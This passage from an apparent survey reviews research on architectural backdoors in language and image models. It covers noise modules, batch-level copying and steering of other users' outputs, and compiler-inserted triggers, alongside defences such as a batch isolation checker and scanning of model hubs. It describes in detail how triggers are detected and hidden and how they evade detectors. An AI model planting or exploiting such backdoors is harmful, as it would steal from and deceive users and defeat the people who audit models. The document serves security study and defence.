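Miah and Bi count a text as successfully attacked if the entropy of the model's answers across runs exceeds 0.5. By this standard, the attack on BERT succeeded on every text in four of the datasets and on 98.6% of those in IMDB. The threshold is rather low, though, since in a task with two classes the entropy reaches 0.5 even when the model gives the same answer in 89% of runs.

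The paper does not discuss that a user could expose this backdoor by running a text twice and comparing the scores, without knowing anything about the trigger. An ordinary trained classifier gives the same text practically the same scores every time. In the same measurements, however, the average entropy on clean texts was between 0.03 and 0.06, presumably because the module always adds a little noise.

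### Training, poisoning and the Onion defence

The module has no trainable weights, so training can't change it directly. To test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, Miah and Bi compared it with BadNL, a method that plants a trigger word by poisoning the training texts. They fine-tuned backdoored models on new tasks, for example moving from AG News to another collection of news stories and from IMDB to SST-2. The trigger largely stopped working in the poisoned models, while the models with the noise module kept almost the same accuracy on texts containing the trigger. Miah and Bi report these results only in a chart.

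Before any fine-tuning, BadNL was at least as good an attack as the noise module. On AG News, poisoning one training text in 1,000 lowered triggered accuracy to 25.7%, compared with 33.9% for the module. On Emotion, the same amount of poison had almost no effect. Poisoning one text in 200 lowered triggered accuracy to 34.9%, compared with 23.9% for the module, and Miah and Bi conclude that their method does better there. This comparison is unfair to BadNL, which is a targeted attack. Even if it sends every text to the attacker's class, the model is still right about the texts that belong in that class. That 34.9% may be their share of the dataset, in which case the attacker has full control over the answer.

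The only evidence on training from scratch comes from the smallest model, which has 0.5 million weights, less than twice as many as the digit-reading network from 2017. Miah and Bi put the module after the embedding table, in the attention layer, at the output, or in all three places. On Financial News, the trigger lowered accuracy from 75–80% to 7–18%.

These accuracies are less precise than they look. Nearly all of this model's scores are what one would get from testing only 13 texts from AG News, 60 from Financial News, 68 from SST-2, 102 from IMDB and 115 from Emotion, although the paper lists validation sets of 3,000 to 19,140 texts. Such small samples would also explain why the clean model scores 84.6% on AG News (11 out of 13) and two of the backdoored models score 100%.

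The entropy results have much finer steps, so they probably cover the full sets. They show that the trigger made the answers vary on at least 96.8% of texts in every dataset except IMDB, wherever the module was placed. On IMDB, the figure was between 57% and 71%. So the backdoor survives training from scratch in this model, although less reliably on IMDB.

It lacks the guarantee that multiplying the output by zero provides. Noise drowns out the features only if it is much larger than they are, and training can change the size of the features. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 would barely affect a network whose features were 1,000 times larger. The weak noise on clean texts even pushes training to enlarge the features, because larger features are easier for the model to read. The experiments suggest that this effect was too small to matter here.

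Miah and Bi also tried two defences that look for trigger words in the input. One, BDDR, removes words one at a time and measures how the output probabilities change. It failed because the answers to a triggered text change at random anyway.

The other, Onion, uses a separate language model to find words that make a sentence less natural, and deletes them before the classifier sees the text. It raised triggered accuracy from 34.1% to 81.8% on AG News and from 60.9% to 85.0% on IMDB. On Financial News, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 54.8%, which Miah and Bi describe as a slight increase. Onion also sometimes deletes useful words, and task accuracy on AG News fell by about four percentage points. Like other defences that clean up the input, it doesn't depend on where the backdoor is. It would find a trigger that reads naturally, like ImpNet's pattern of "and"s, much harder to detect.

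An attacker can't use the noise module to choose the model's answer. Miah and Bi report in an appendix that when they added a large constant to the noise, BERT gave every text the same label, but not one they had picked. Similarly, nobody had picked Will Smith for the checkerboard layer in 2022.

Their paper is therefore good evidence that a weight-agnostic backdoor can disrupt a transformer that classifies text and keep working after further training. It provides little evidence about chatbots, because none of the three models generates text. Childress and colleagues nevertheless cite it as work on "GPT-style models" that helps confirm that architectural backdoors have reached language models with billions of weights. The largest model in the paper is BERT, and the smallest LLaMA-2 model is about 64 times its size.

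## 2025: altered computation graphs in text-generating models

Miah and Bi's noise module could make a text classifier guess, but the attacker could not choose the answer. In May 2025, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a backdoor into the architecture of text-generating language models and aimed it at other people using the same model. SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, later accepted their paper, *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*.

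### Why users share a batch

A language model uses nearly all its weights to produce each token, and the processor has to fetch them from memory every time. The weights file for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, is 5.7 gigabytes. Serving one user at a time would leave most of the hardware idle, so servers collect requests from several users into a batch, run the model once on all of them and send each user their own result. With eight users in the batch, one pass through the weights yields eight tokens.

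During that pass, the users' data sit side by side in the same arrays of numbers. An ordinary model doesn't mix them. If $x_i$ is the input of user $i$ and there are $B$ users, the model computes

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_B)=\bigl(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_B)\bigr),$$

so each user's output depends only on that user's input. This property is called batch isolation. It holds because every operation in the computation graph happens to treat the users separately, and anyone who can edit the graph can add an operation that doesn't.

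Some models break the isolation between users by accident. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and in some designs each subnetwork can take only a limited number of tokens. One user's tokens can then affect where another's go. In 2024, Yona and colleagues used this effect to steal other users' prompts, and Hayes and colleagues used it to manipulate other users' answers. Küchler and colleagues described these leaks as inefficient and wanted a backdoor that would work quickly in any model.

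### Copying, replacing and steering

The attacker has to alter the graph before the server loads it, and later use the service like any other customer. They send a prompt that contains the trigger and wait until it shares a batch with another customer's prompt. Only the graph is compromised in this scenario, and the server and compiler work correctly.

Let $t$ be 1 if the trigger detector finds the trigger in the attacker's prompt, and 0 otherwise. Let $y_1$ be the attacker's output, $y_2$ the victim's output and $h_2$ the victim's features inside the model. In principle, the three attacks are

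$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{copying:}\quad & \tilde y_1=(1-t)\,y_1+t\,y_2\\
\text{replacing:}\quad & \tilde y_2=(1-t)\,y_2+t\,y_1\\
\text{steering:}\quad & \tilde h_2=h_2+t\,s
\end{aligned}
$$

where $s$ is a direction that the attacker has worked out in advance. If $t$ is 0, nothing changes.

Copying sends the victim's answer to the attacker as well as to the victim. Replacing sends the victim the answer to the attacker's prompt. Fixed operations can't write a fluent reply, and replacing partly solves this because the model itself answers a prompt the attacker chose. But the reply is unrelated to the victim's question unless the attacker can guess its subject.

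Neither attack reveals the victim's question, because the model has already processed it by the time the detector responds. Steering can expose the question by pushing the model to repeat the prompt in its answer, but only the victim would see that answer, so the attacker would presumably have to copy the output as well.

Küchler and colleagues assume that copying and replacing always work once the trigger fires, because both only move numbers from one place to another. They did not measure either. In a real service, both could fail for at least two reasons.

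The published example assumes that the attacker and the victim have fixed places in the batch, but under the paper's threat model the server may assign places at random. With eight places, the attacker would get the right one an eighth of the time. They could keep trying, but they couldn't choose whose answer they got.

The other reason is that the example copies logits, and the server chooses the tokens afterwards. If it always takes the highest-scoring token, the attacker gets the victim's text exactly. But many services draw tokens at random, separately for each user. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the attacker and the victim receive the same token in $0.9^2+0.1^2$, or 82%, of cases. The stolen text would usually keep the gist of the victim's answer, with some wrong words.

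The additions are tiny. Gemma-2B's graph contains more than 4,000 operations, and copying and replacing together add 19. The file grows by 8 kilobytes.

### The steering experiments

Steering is less predictable than copying or replacing, so the researchers measured how often it worked. They tested it on three models: Gemma-2B-IT, a version of Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions; Qwen2-VL-2B, which processes images as well as text; and Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland.

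For Gemma, they took 100 random samples of web text and paired each one with the reply they wanted. They froze the whole model except for one or two of its feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately, and fine-tuned those for ten epochs. The difference between the new weights and the old ones, $\Delta W$, became the steering direction. The altered graph uses

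$$W_{\text{used}}=W+t\,\Delta W,$$

so the original weights apply until the trigger appears.

On 100 test samples, steering at the best single layer raised the rate at which Gemma repeated the user's prompt from 8% to 88%. The rate rose from 6% to 100% for Qwen and from 5% to 99% for Apertus. The unaltered models' rates aren't zero because models sometimes quote a question before answering it. With 100 samples, Gemma's 88% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

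The table shows the share of Gemma's outputs that contained the intended text, for the best layer. Other layers did far worse. In the first two columns, the intended text was a repeat of the prompt, with different introductory words in each. In the third it was a refusal containing the word "sorry", and in the fourth a threat to report the user to a security team.

| Altered layers | Prompt, first wording | Prompt, second wording | Refusal | Threat |
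|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| 0 | 51% | 59% | 21% | 12% |
| 1 | 10% | 74% | 9% | 99% |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 67% | 12% |
| 0 and 1 | 65% | 73% | 55% | 99% |
| 1 and 2 | 78% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| 2 and 3 | 85% | 86% | 78% | 3% |
| 6 and 7 | 7% | 93% | 42% | 3% |

Layer 1 works almost every time for producing the threat, but almost never for repeating the prompt with the first wording. The success rate for layers 6 and 7 rises from 7% to 93% when only the words in front of the prompt change. There is no obvious pattern, so an attacker would have to test each combination. This isn't very difficult, because the attacker has the model and can run as many tests as they like before releasing it.

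The criterion is also lenient, because the intended words only have to appear somewhere in the output. In one of the paper's examples, a user mentions a stomach ache. The unaltered model lists possible causes, while the steered model replies that it has to report the user for inappropriate language and then repeats this several times. This output counts as a success, but a victim would know at once that something was wrong.

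### A detector that depends on the weights

The detector in this backdoor stays active for the whole reply because it reads the key-value cache. But reading the cache makes the detector depend on the model's weights, unlike the 2022 checkerboard layer.

Leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of word order, the first layer computes the cached values, called keys, as

$$k_p=W_K\,e_p,$$

where $e_p$ is the embedding of the token at position $p$ and $W_K$ is a matrix of weights. The detector condenses the keys from the start of the attacker's prompt into a single number. It then compares this number with a stored constant and responds only if the two nearly match. To find the constant, the attacker runs the finished model once on a prompt with the trigger and notes the result.

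Both the embeddings and $W_K$ come from training. If a user discards them and trains the same graph from random values, the trigger will produce a different number that no longer matches the stored constant. Retraining from scratch should therefore break this detector. This is a strong inference from the design, not an experimental result.

Fine-tuning could also break the detector, because it accepts only a narrow range around the constant and even a small change to the first layer's weights could push the value outside it. But many people fine-tune only a small set of added weights. If these don't change the embeddings or the first layer's keys, the detector will keep working.

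A detector that read the token numbers instead would avoid this problem. Küchler and colleagues chose the cache because it was simple and kept the detector active, and they note that other constructions exist. Their attack targets people who run a model as delivered, so it didn't need to survive retraining.

The three effects also differ in whether they depend on the model's weights. Copying and replacing only move outputs between users, so they would work with any weights. Steering uses a direction taken from one trained model, so it depends on that model's weights. A backdoor survives retraining only if both its detector and its effect still work with the new weights.

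The researchers inserted their backdoor into an ONNX file. As with DeepPayload, a developer who retrains the model from its source code and exports a new file would remove the backdoor.

### Proving that users can't affect each other

The same paper proposes a defence, the batch isolation checker. It analyses the computation graph before the model runs and doesn't require knowledge of the trigger. It tries to prove that no user's data can reach another user's output, rather than searching for a backdoor.

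The checker first gives each user a number and labels every value in that user's input with it. It also records which label each part of the output should have. Weights and other constants get a neutral label.

The checker then follows the labels through the graph, one operation at a time. An operation on a single value, such as ReLU, keeps the label as it is. An addition merges the labels of the two values it adds. A matrix multiplication merges the labels of all the values that contribute to each result. If an operation only rearranges data, the checker rearranges the labels in the same way.

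When the model uses user 1's data to select a value, the result reveals something about user 1 even if the value came from elsewhere. The result's label therefore has to include user 1 as well as the source of every value that the model might select. A random number belongs to no user, but if the model uses one to select a value, the checker has to treat every available value as a possible selection.

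At the end, the checker compares the output's labels with the expected ones. If each part of the output carries only the label of the user who will receive it, the model is safe to batch at that input size.

Keeping a full list of users for every value would be expensive. With 32 users there are about 4.3 billion possible lists, and a model's arrays contain millions of values. Küchler and colleagues noticed that the checker doesn't need the list. It only has to know whether a value depends on nobody, on one user or on more than one, and the smallest and largest label are enough for that. The rule for merging two labels is

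$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\bigl(\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)\bigr).$$

A value that depends only on user 1 has the label $(1,1)$, and one that depends only on user 2 has $(2,2)$. Merging them gives

$$(1,1)\star(2,2)=(1,2).$$

The two numbers differ, so at least two users have influenced the value. If it appears in anyone's output, there is a leak. The neutral label is $(+\infty,-\infty)$, which changes nothing when merged with another: $(1,1)\star(+\infty,-\infty)=(1,1)$. (The full version carries an additional mark for random values.)

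The next table follows two users through the attacks, with user 1 as the attacker.

| Stage | User 1's data | User 2's data |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1,1) | (2,2) |
| After multiplication by the weights | (1,1) | (2,2) |
| Output of the unaltered model | (1,1) | (2,2) |
| Output with copying | **(1,2)** | (2,2) |
| Output with replacing | (1,1) | **(1,2)** |
| Output with steering | (1,1) | **(1,2)** |

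The checker doesn't have to set off the backdoor, because a label records what could influence a value, even if it doesn't on a particular run. In the steering row, the added direction $s$ is a constant with a neutral label, but the detector's result $t$ comes from user 1's prompt and has the label $(1,1)$. Adding $t\,s$ to user 2's features therefore gives the label $(1,2)$ even when $t$ is 0.

With three users, a value that depends on users 1 and 3 gets the label $(1,3)$, whether or not it also depends on user 2. This ambiguity doesn't matter, because the value is already a leak. Later operations can't hide the leak, since they never raise the smaller number or lower the larger one.

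The check occasionally raises a false alarm. If a graph adds user 2's value to user 1's and then subtracts it again, the result depends only on user 1, but its label is still $(1,2)$. For a safety check, a false alarm is better than a missed leak. A model that passes has no such leak, as long as the rule for every operation is correct.

### What the checker found on Hugging Face

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on public models from the ONNX Community, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 3 May 2025 it had 546 repositories, and they used the 519 with permissive licences. Removing near-duplicates left 1,680 model files, about a terabyte in all. Checking even the largest took less than 30 minutes on a server without graphics processors.

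The checker proved 361 files free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. It reached neither verdict on the other 1,050, more than 60% of the total. A file didn't reach the final check if it failed a basic test of validity, if the sizes of its arrays weren't fixed in advance, if it was unclear whether and where the model handled batches, or if it contained an operation for which the checker had no rule. Missing rules will remain a problem because new operations appear all the time.

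The 269 leaks showed no sign of malice. They all came from a standard operation for dynamic quantization, which makes a model faster by rounding its numbers to 256 levels while it runs. The operation has to decide how far apart the levels are. It does this by finding the smallest and largest values in the whole array $X$, which contains every user's data:

$$\alpha=\frac{\max(X)-\min(X)}{255}$$

Suppose all values in a batch lie between −1 and 1.55. The step $\alpha$ is then 0.01, and user 1's value of 0.51 stays 0.51. If user 2 sends data that produces a value of 9.2, the step becomes 0.04, and user 1's value becomes 0.52. This change gives user 1 slight evidence that someone else's data contained a large number.

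Küchler and colleagues thought this might be difficult to exploit. A year later, Foerster, Ilia Shumailov (also one of Küchler's co-authors) and colleagues showed in *Quantamination* (2026) that it was possible, at least in the laboratory. They put one attacker and one victim in the same batch. The attacker knew which model was running and could calculate how each possible token from the victim would alter the attacker's own output. By comparing these predictions with the actual output, the attacker recovered between 99.6% and 100% of the victim's tokens. This required only the probability of the top-scoring token, which some services report to their users.

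The attack is easiest with a batch of two, and larger batches add noise. Foerster and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill all the other places in a larger batch with copies of the same request, which recreates the two-request case. Differences between machines in a real data centre would complicate the attack further. But the weakness is common. The researchers found it in four popular software frameworks, and in three of them it is the default for some form of dynamic quantization. The simple remedy is to calculate a separate step for each token, which removes the leak entirely. Many language-model servers already do this because it is more accurate.

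These models have no backdoor, because nobody planted one, but they show that a graph can break isolation with a single ordinary operation that a reviewer would be unlikely to question.

A pass from the checker applies only to the input sizes examined. An attacker could build a backdoor that works only at another size, so an operator has to check every size the service will use. The checker can't handle models whose array sizes depend on users' data, and it doesn't cover timing leaks or faults in the server or compiler.

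A pass rules out only one kind of harm. If the trigger in user 1's prompt changes only user 1's answer, every label stays $(1,1)$ and the model passes. All the backdoors from 2022 and 2024 would pass, including the one that multiplies the output by zero. The 361 files are therefore safe for batching at the sizes tested, but they could still contain other backdoors.

### Other language models, 2025 and 2026

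In *ShadowLogic* (October 2025), Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring showed that editing a graph file could make the language models Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 behave differently when a trigger was present. They did not test whether the change would survive fine-tuning.

The closest later work is an attack on models that answer questions about images, which Briglia and colleagues published in July 2026. They altered LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which both use a language model to write answers. When the question contained the trigger, LLaVA refused to answer 98.7% of harmless questions in one collection and 99.8% in another, and Qwen refused all of them. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same. In other tests, both models described every harmful image as harmless and nearly always said that BMW made other companies' cars.

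The word "image" triggered refusals. People often use that word when they ask about a picture, so a real attacker would need a rarer trigger to keep the backdoor hidden for long.

The detector in this attack compares token numbers, so unlike the one in the key-value cache, it is weight-agnostic. Briglia and colleagues argue that it will therefore survive fine-tuning. For the detector this follows from the design, as long as the tokenizer stays the same. The effect is another matter, because it relies on a steering direction taken from the trained model:

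$$s=\lambda\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the model's average internal state on 32 prompts that it refuses, $\mu_B$ is the average on 32 harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Even when the weights don't change, the results depend heavily on the strength and on the prompts used to calculate the direction. On LLaVA, half the best strength caused refusals in only 34.6% of cases, and one and a half times the best strength in 12.9%, because too strong a push spoils the text. A direction calculated from prompts without an accompanying image reached 64.8% instead of 98.7%. If such small differences matter this much, the direction is very unlikely to work in a model retrained from random weights. Light fine-tuning may well leave it intact, but the paper argues this from the design and reports no test.

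The entries compare the language-model attacks by what each half of an attack depends on. They are inferred from the designs. Only the noise module has been tested with training from scratch, in a model with 0.5 million weights.

| Attack | Trigger detector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noise module, 2024 | Weight-agnostic | Largely weight-agnostic, but only disrupts |
| Copying and replacing, 2025 | Depends on the weights | Weight-agnostic |
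| Steering another user, 2025 | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Steering in image-and-text models, 2026 | Weight-agnostic | Depends on the weights |

A weight-agnostic detector could in principle work with a weight-agnostic effect that gives the attacker more control than noise does. But no one appears to have published such a backdoor for a large text-generating model, or trained a model containing one from scratch to see whether the backdoor survives. Li and colleagues, whose altered model code steals secrets during fine-tuning, did not test training from scratch either. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put their backdoor in a language model's learned memory tables and the weights that read them. It is a weight backdoor because they left the computation graph unchanged.

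Briglia and colleagues also repeated the 2024 test of whether people notice the altered code, this time with 14 participants, three of whom worked in industry. Each participant compared clean and altered versions of the same two models, which avoids the main flaw of the earlier study. In the first 15 minutes, before any warning, eight preferred the altered Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the altered BLIP, a smaller model that matches images with text. Nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP.

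Software that monitored the model's internal states did much better. Briglia and colleagues trained a detector on clean inputs to recognise how these states normally change from layer to layer. For the refusal attack on Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones, and further analysis identified the trigger word in 499 of the 500. But it can detect the attack only once someone sends the trigger, and an attacker could spread the push over several layers so that each change is less noticeable, as Briglia and colleagues acknowledge.

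## 2025 and 2026: how an altered architecture reaches a user

An architectural backdoor does nothing until someone runs the altered model. Several people usually handle a model between its author and a working service, and most of them have a chance to change the architecture.

### From the author's code to a running service

Suppose a research group publishes the code of an image classifier. Another developer copies the code, trains the model and uploads it to a hub, a website for sharing models. Someone else converts it to an ONNX file. A company then compiles the file for its own computers, or pays a hosting provider to run it.

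| Stage | Who could change the architecture | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Copied code | The author, or anyone who republishes the code | A reader who compares it with the original project |
| Model hub | The uploader, or an intruder in the uploader's account | The hub's scanners, or a user who reads the repository |
| Exported graph | The person who converts the model, or the developers of the conversion software | Someone who repeats the export and compares the results |
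| Compiler | The compiler's developers, or an outside contributor | A reviewer of the compiler's source code |
| Hosting provider | The provider's staff, or an intruder | Usually nobody outside the provider |

The hosting provider's customers are in the weakest position because they see only their inputs and the model's outputs. Accuracy tests won't expose a hidden trigger, and if the trigger is a digital signature, no efficient test of the outputs will expose it either.

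Model hubs differ from ordinary download sites because a model may come with its own code. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026. For most standard designs, the repository needs only a configuration file giving the design's name and layer sizes, because the user's own library supplies the code. If the library lacks code for a design, such as one with a new kind of attention, the repository includes Python code that runs on the user's machine.

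Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user explicitly allows it, but the permission covers the whole program. A user who allows it to get an unusual attention layer also allows any trigger detector or ordinary malware in the same file. If the uploader later changes the code, the library can run the new version unless the user has told it to keep to a specific one.

Hugging Face's website shows warnings about flagged models, but Protect AI, a company that scans models for security problems, reported in an older article that no warning appeared when a program loaded one. By then the company had scanned more than 400,000 models and found 3,354, less than 1%, that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Many of those functions may have been there for good reasons.

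### Which files contain an architecture

Safetensors is now a common format for sharing weights. A safetensors file consists of a short header, which gives the name, shape and number type of each array, followed by the numbers themselves. The file contains no operations, so it can't include an altered pooling layer. Loading it also can't run code, whereas loading a file in pickle, the older format behind many PyTorch files, can.

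An ONNX file includes the model's operations, so an attacker can put a backdoor in its graph, as HiddenLayer, the company behind ShadowLogic, points out. Many people regard the format as safe because opening a file doesn't run arbitrary Python code, but the model inside may still misclassify every image with a checkerboard in the corner.

A cautious user can load the weights from a safetensors file into an implementation that they already trust. This removes any backdoor that was in the supplier's graph or code. It also costs nothing in accuracy if the trigger detector was exact. Pooling and logic gates have no weights, so the same file fits the clean and the altered version of a network without an error. (For the same reason, the file gives no hint that its author trained the altered version.)

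The precaution leaves several other routes open. The weights may contain their own backdoor, and the supplier's code may be the only implementation of a new design. A compiler may also change any model after the user loads it.

### Backdoors that appear during compilation

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how a compiler could put a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean. Clifford and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks with ImpNet. They altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it adds a trigger detector to the model it compiles. Retraining gives no protection, because the compiler adds the detector again the next time the user compiles the model.

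They describe three ways to deliver the attack. An attacker could publish a compiled model, publish a ready-to-run copy of the compiler, or contribute a new component to a real compiler project, such as support for a new chip. The last is the hardest because the project's developers may read the code. But automatic code checkers look for programming errors, which the malicious component doesn't contain.

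ImpNet also works on images. Its trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which some colour values differ from the others by a single step, too little for a person to see. Each of the 300 values either matches its reference colour or doesn't, which gives

$$2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}$$

possible patterns, far too many for a defender to try.

Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled BERT model with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code, to see whether an expert could find the backdoor. The backdoor had left the program's overall structure unchanged but added about 600 lines to a function of about 12,000, including calls to three new functions whose names hinted at their purpose. An attacker could remove those names before distributing the compiled model. The researchers concluded that someone who knows exactly what the attack looks like could detect it at this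 stage, but that detection is otherwise impractical.

As a partial defence, they suggest running the model twice, once on the original input and once with a little random noise added. The noise should destroy the delicate image trigger, so a large difference between the two answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. They mainly advise users of safety-critical models to refuse compiled models and any compiler they can't verify.

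That advice assumes that a verified compiler is harmless. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, showed that an attacker can exploit an honest, unmodified one. Their attack relies on rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1.00+0.004)+0.004 &\;\rightarrow\; 1.00+0.004 \;\rightarrow\; 1.00\\
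1.00+(0.004+0.004) &\;\rightarrow\; 1.00+0.008 \;\rightarrow\; 1.01
\end{aligned}
$$

Compilers rearrange calculations like this to make models faster. Real software keeps more digits, so the effect is much smaller. Chen and colleagues tested three image models with three compilers on two kinds of processor. They found that compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth and never changed the predicted label on the 100 test images used for each model.

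But a neural network can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If the next layer subtracts 1.00 from each sum above and applies ReLU, the results are 0 and 0.01, and later weights can scale the 0.01 up to any size. The attacker trains the model so that its values cross such a threshold only if the input contains the trigger and the model has been through the compiler.

The researchers tested this on six image models with the same three compilers and two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect beyond chance, and four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, detected no backdoor. After compilation, the models assigned the attacker's label to between 96.6% and 100% of triggered images. The compiled and original models agreed on at least 99.9% of clean images. The attack also worked on about 99% of texts given to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used as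 classifiers.

An attacker can target a single compiler. In one test, the trigger succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. It did no better than chance with the same compiler on a CPU, or with two other compilers on either processor. Someone who checked the model with a different compiler would miss the backdoor.

Although the compiler activates it, this is a weight backdoor. The network's operations are ordinary, and retraining from scratch on clean data should remove it. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% on two ten-class models, where chance is about 10%. On a 100-class model, the rate fell to 5%, where chance is about 1%.

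Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for what they call natural triggers, and reported finding them in 31. They first adjusted an image until the model scored two labels almost equally, so that the compiler's rounding could change which label it gave. They then replaced as much of the image as possible with random values while the label still changed at least 80% of the time. In one example they could replace 25,373 pixels, which would leave about half of the image in place if it had the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Nobody planted these triggers, and nobody could use them to give an arbitrary picture a chosen label. But they show that tests run before compilation can miss behavior in the compiled model.

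### What scanners have found in public repositories

Laboratory attacks don't show whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor against real users. The largest body of evidence comes from Guardian, a scanner that Protect AI began running on Hugging Face's models in October 2024. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), by 1 April 2025 Guardian had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and raised about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models.

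These findings cover every kind of issue the scanner looks for. Most of its rules concern files that can run code when loaded, an ability Protect AI flags "regardless of intent". The company says its scanner recognises architectural backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow files, but doesn't say how many of the 352,000 findings concern them. It also says it aims to reduce false positives.

In the introduction to a later survey, Childress and colleagues write as if all 352,000 findings concerned suspicious additions to a model's graph, and present them as real-world evidence of architectural backdoors. They are more careful later in the survey, when they discuss SoccerTwos.onnx, a public file that the scanner marked as containing an architectural backdoor. They note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger such a branch, and treat the flagged files as suspicious rather than as confirmed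 attacks.

The scanner's database, which the security company Palo Alto Networks now runs, gives further reasons for doubt. Two entries from October 2024, *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*, have the same flag as SoccerTwos. Pyramids, SnowballTarget and SoccerTwos are all practice games for ML-Agents, a toolkit for training game-playing programs. People who train agents in these games export them with the same software. If that software adds an unusual group of operations to each file, the scanner will flag many hobbyists' files. This seems much more likely than several attackers targeting beginners' agents, though nobody appears to have published an analysis that settles it.

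Models from large companies are flagged too. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records a July 2026 scan that marked a model in NVIDIA's own repository as "Suspicious" under the same rule. The entry doesn't give the location of the supposed backdoor, a trigger or any other evidence. Yet Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200*, which defines the rule, states without qualification that a flagged model contains a backdoor. A user who read only the definition would think the scan had confirmed a backdoor, when it had only raised a suspicion.

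A second company, JFrog, has a category for the same problem, called *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*. It describes hidden layers and conditional paths that respond to a trigger. The category shows that JFrog considers the attack possible, which research had already established.

To confirm a case, an analyst would have to find the added operations, work out an input that activates them, and show that the output changes in a way the model's stated purpose doesn't explain. This is feasible for a small detector because the file contains everything the detector needs. No one appears to have published such an analysis for a model that an attacker gave to real users. Childress and colleagues write that forensic scans have confirmed that dormant branches were added during export, but they don't name a model in that passage.

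Attackers have used the same routes for conventional attacks on computers. The survey lists a malicious dependency in PyTorch's test releases in December 2022 and malware in Hugging Face models in February 2024. These incidents are good evidence that attackers can exploit the routes, but they don't indicate that anyone has used them to distribute an altered architecture. The survey also lists models from TrojAI, a benchmark for which researchers inserted the backdoors on purpose.

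### What hashes, signatures and records prove

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the file gives a different hash, so a user can check that a download is identical to the file that someone else examined. The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. If it covers only the weights, an attacker can add a trigger detector that has no weights to the graph, and the hash will stay the same.

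A publisher can also sign the hash. The signature proves that someone with the publisher's secret key released this exact file, which stops an outsider from altering it on a hub or on its way to the user. It doesn't prove that the file is harmless. Clifford and colleagues point out that a user who relies on a signature also has to trust the publisher's whole supply chain. If an honest publisher uses a malicious compiler and signs the result, the signature will be valid even though the file contains a backdoor.

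Provenance records are meant to close this gap. Each record identifies the source code, software versions and machine that produced a file, and a signature protects the record. An auditor can then repeat the process and check whether the result is the same, which would expose a backdoor added during conversion. A backdoor already in the source code would reappear in the auditor's copy, so someone still has to read the code.

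Ordinary software has a standard for such records, called SLSA. GGUF, the main format for running language models on personal computers, has nothing comparable in practice. A GGUF file combines weights, settings and other data. According to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), people redistribute these files without signatures, build records or any record of who has handled them. Model developers tend to release full-size weights, and volunteers make the smaller files that most people download. A developer's signature would not cover these smaller files, because the volunteers have changed every number in them. Users often treat a high download count as a sign of safety instead.

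A registry of known graphs would let a user look up a model's architecture without trusting the person who supplied it. For the graphs that actually run, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, report that no public registry exists, and explain why one would be hard to build. The software that runs a model first rewrites its graph for speed. The result depends on the software's version, the level of optimisation, the add-on for the particular chip and the chip itself. With ten software versions, three levels, five add-ons and ten chips, a single model could have

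$$10\times3\times5\times10=1{,}500$$

legitimate graphs. A registry of graphs before optimisation would be much smaller, and it would still catch a detector that someone had added to an ONNX file. It could not vouch for what happens afterwards. Somebody would also have to examine each graph before listing it, since a registry that accepted every upload would list the backdoored ones too.

A user who has the source code doesn't need a registry and can instead export the model again and compare the two graphs. This is probably the most useful of these checks for an ONNX file, because it detects operations that a third party has added and doesn't require anyone to recognise them as malicious. It works best with the same version of the export software, because a different version may produce many harmless differences.

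### Attacks that leave the graph unchanged

Even a perfect graph comparison misses changes made outside the graph. Rahaman and colleagues demonstrate this by attacking the runtime, the software that carries out a model's operations. Runtimes accept extensions from outside developers, mainly to support new chips, and these extensions can read and change the numbers that pass through them during training.

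The attacker adds an image with a faint mark to the training data and gets the victim to install a malicious extension. When the extension detects the mark, it makes the network train on that image repeatedly. In a test on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image gave a BadNets trigger a success rate of 0.3% without the extension and 97.2% with it. The rate with the extension was 94.7% on CIFAR-100 and 92.9% on the much larger ImageNet, although the paper's introduction reports more than 97% on all three.

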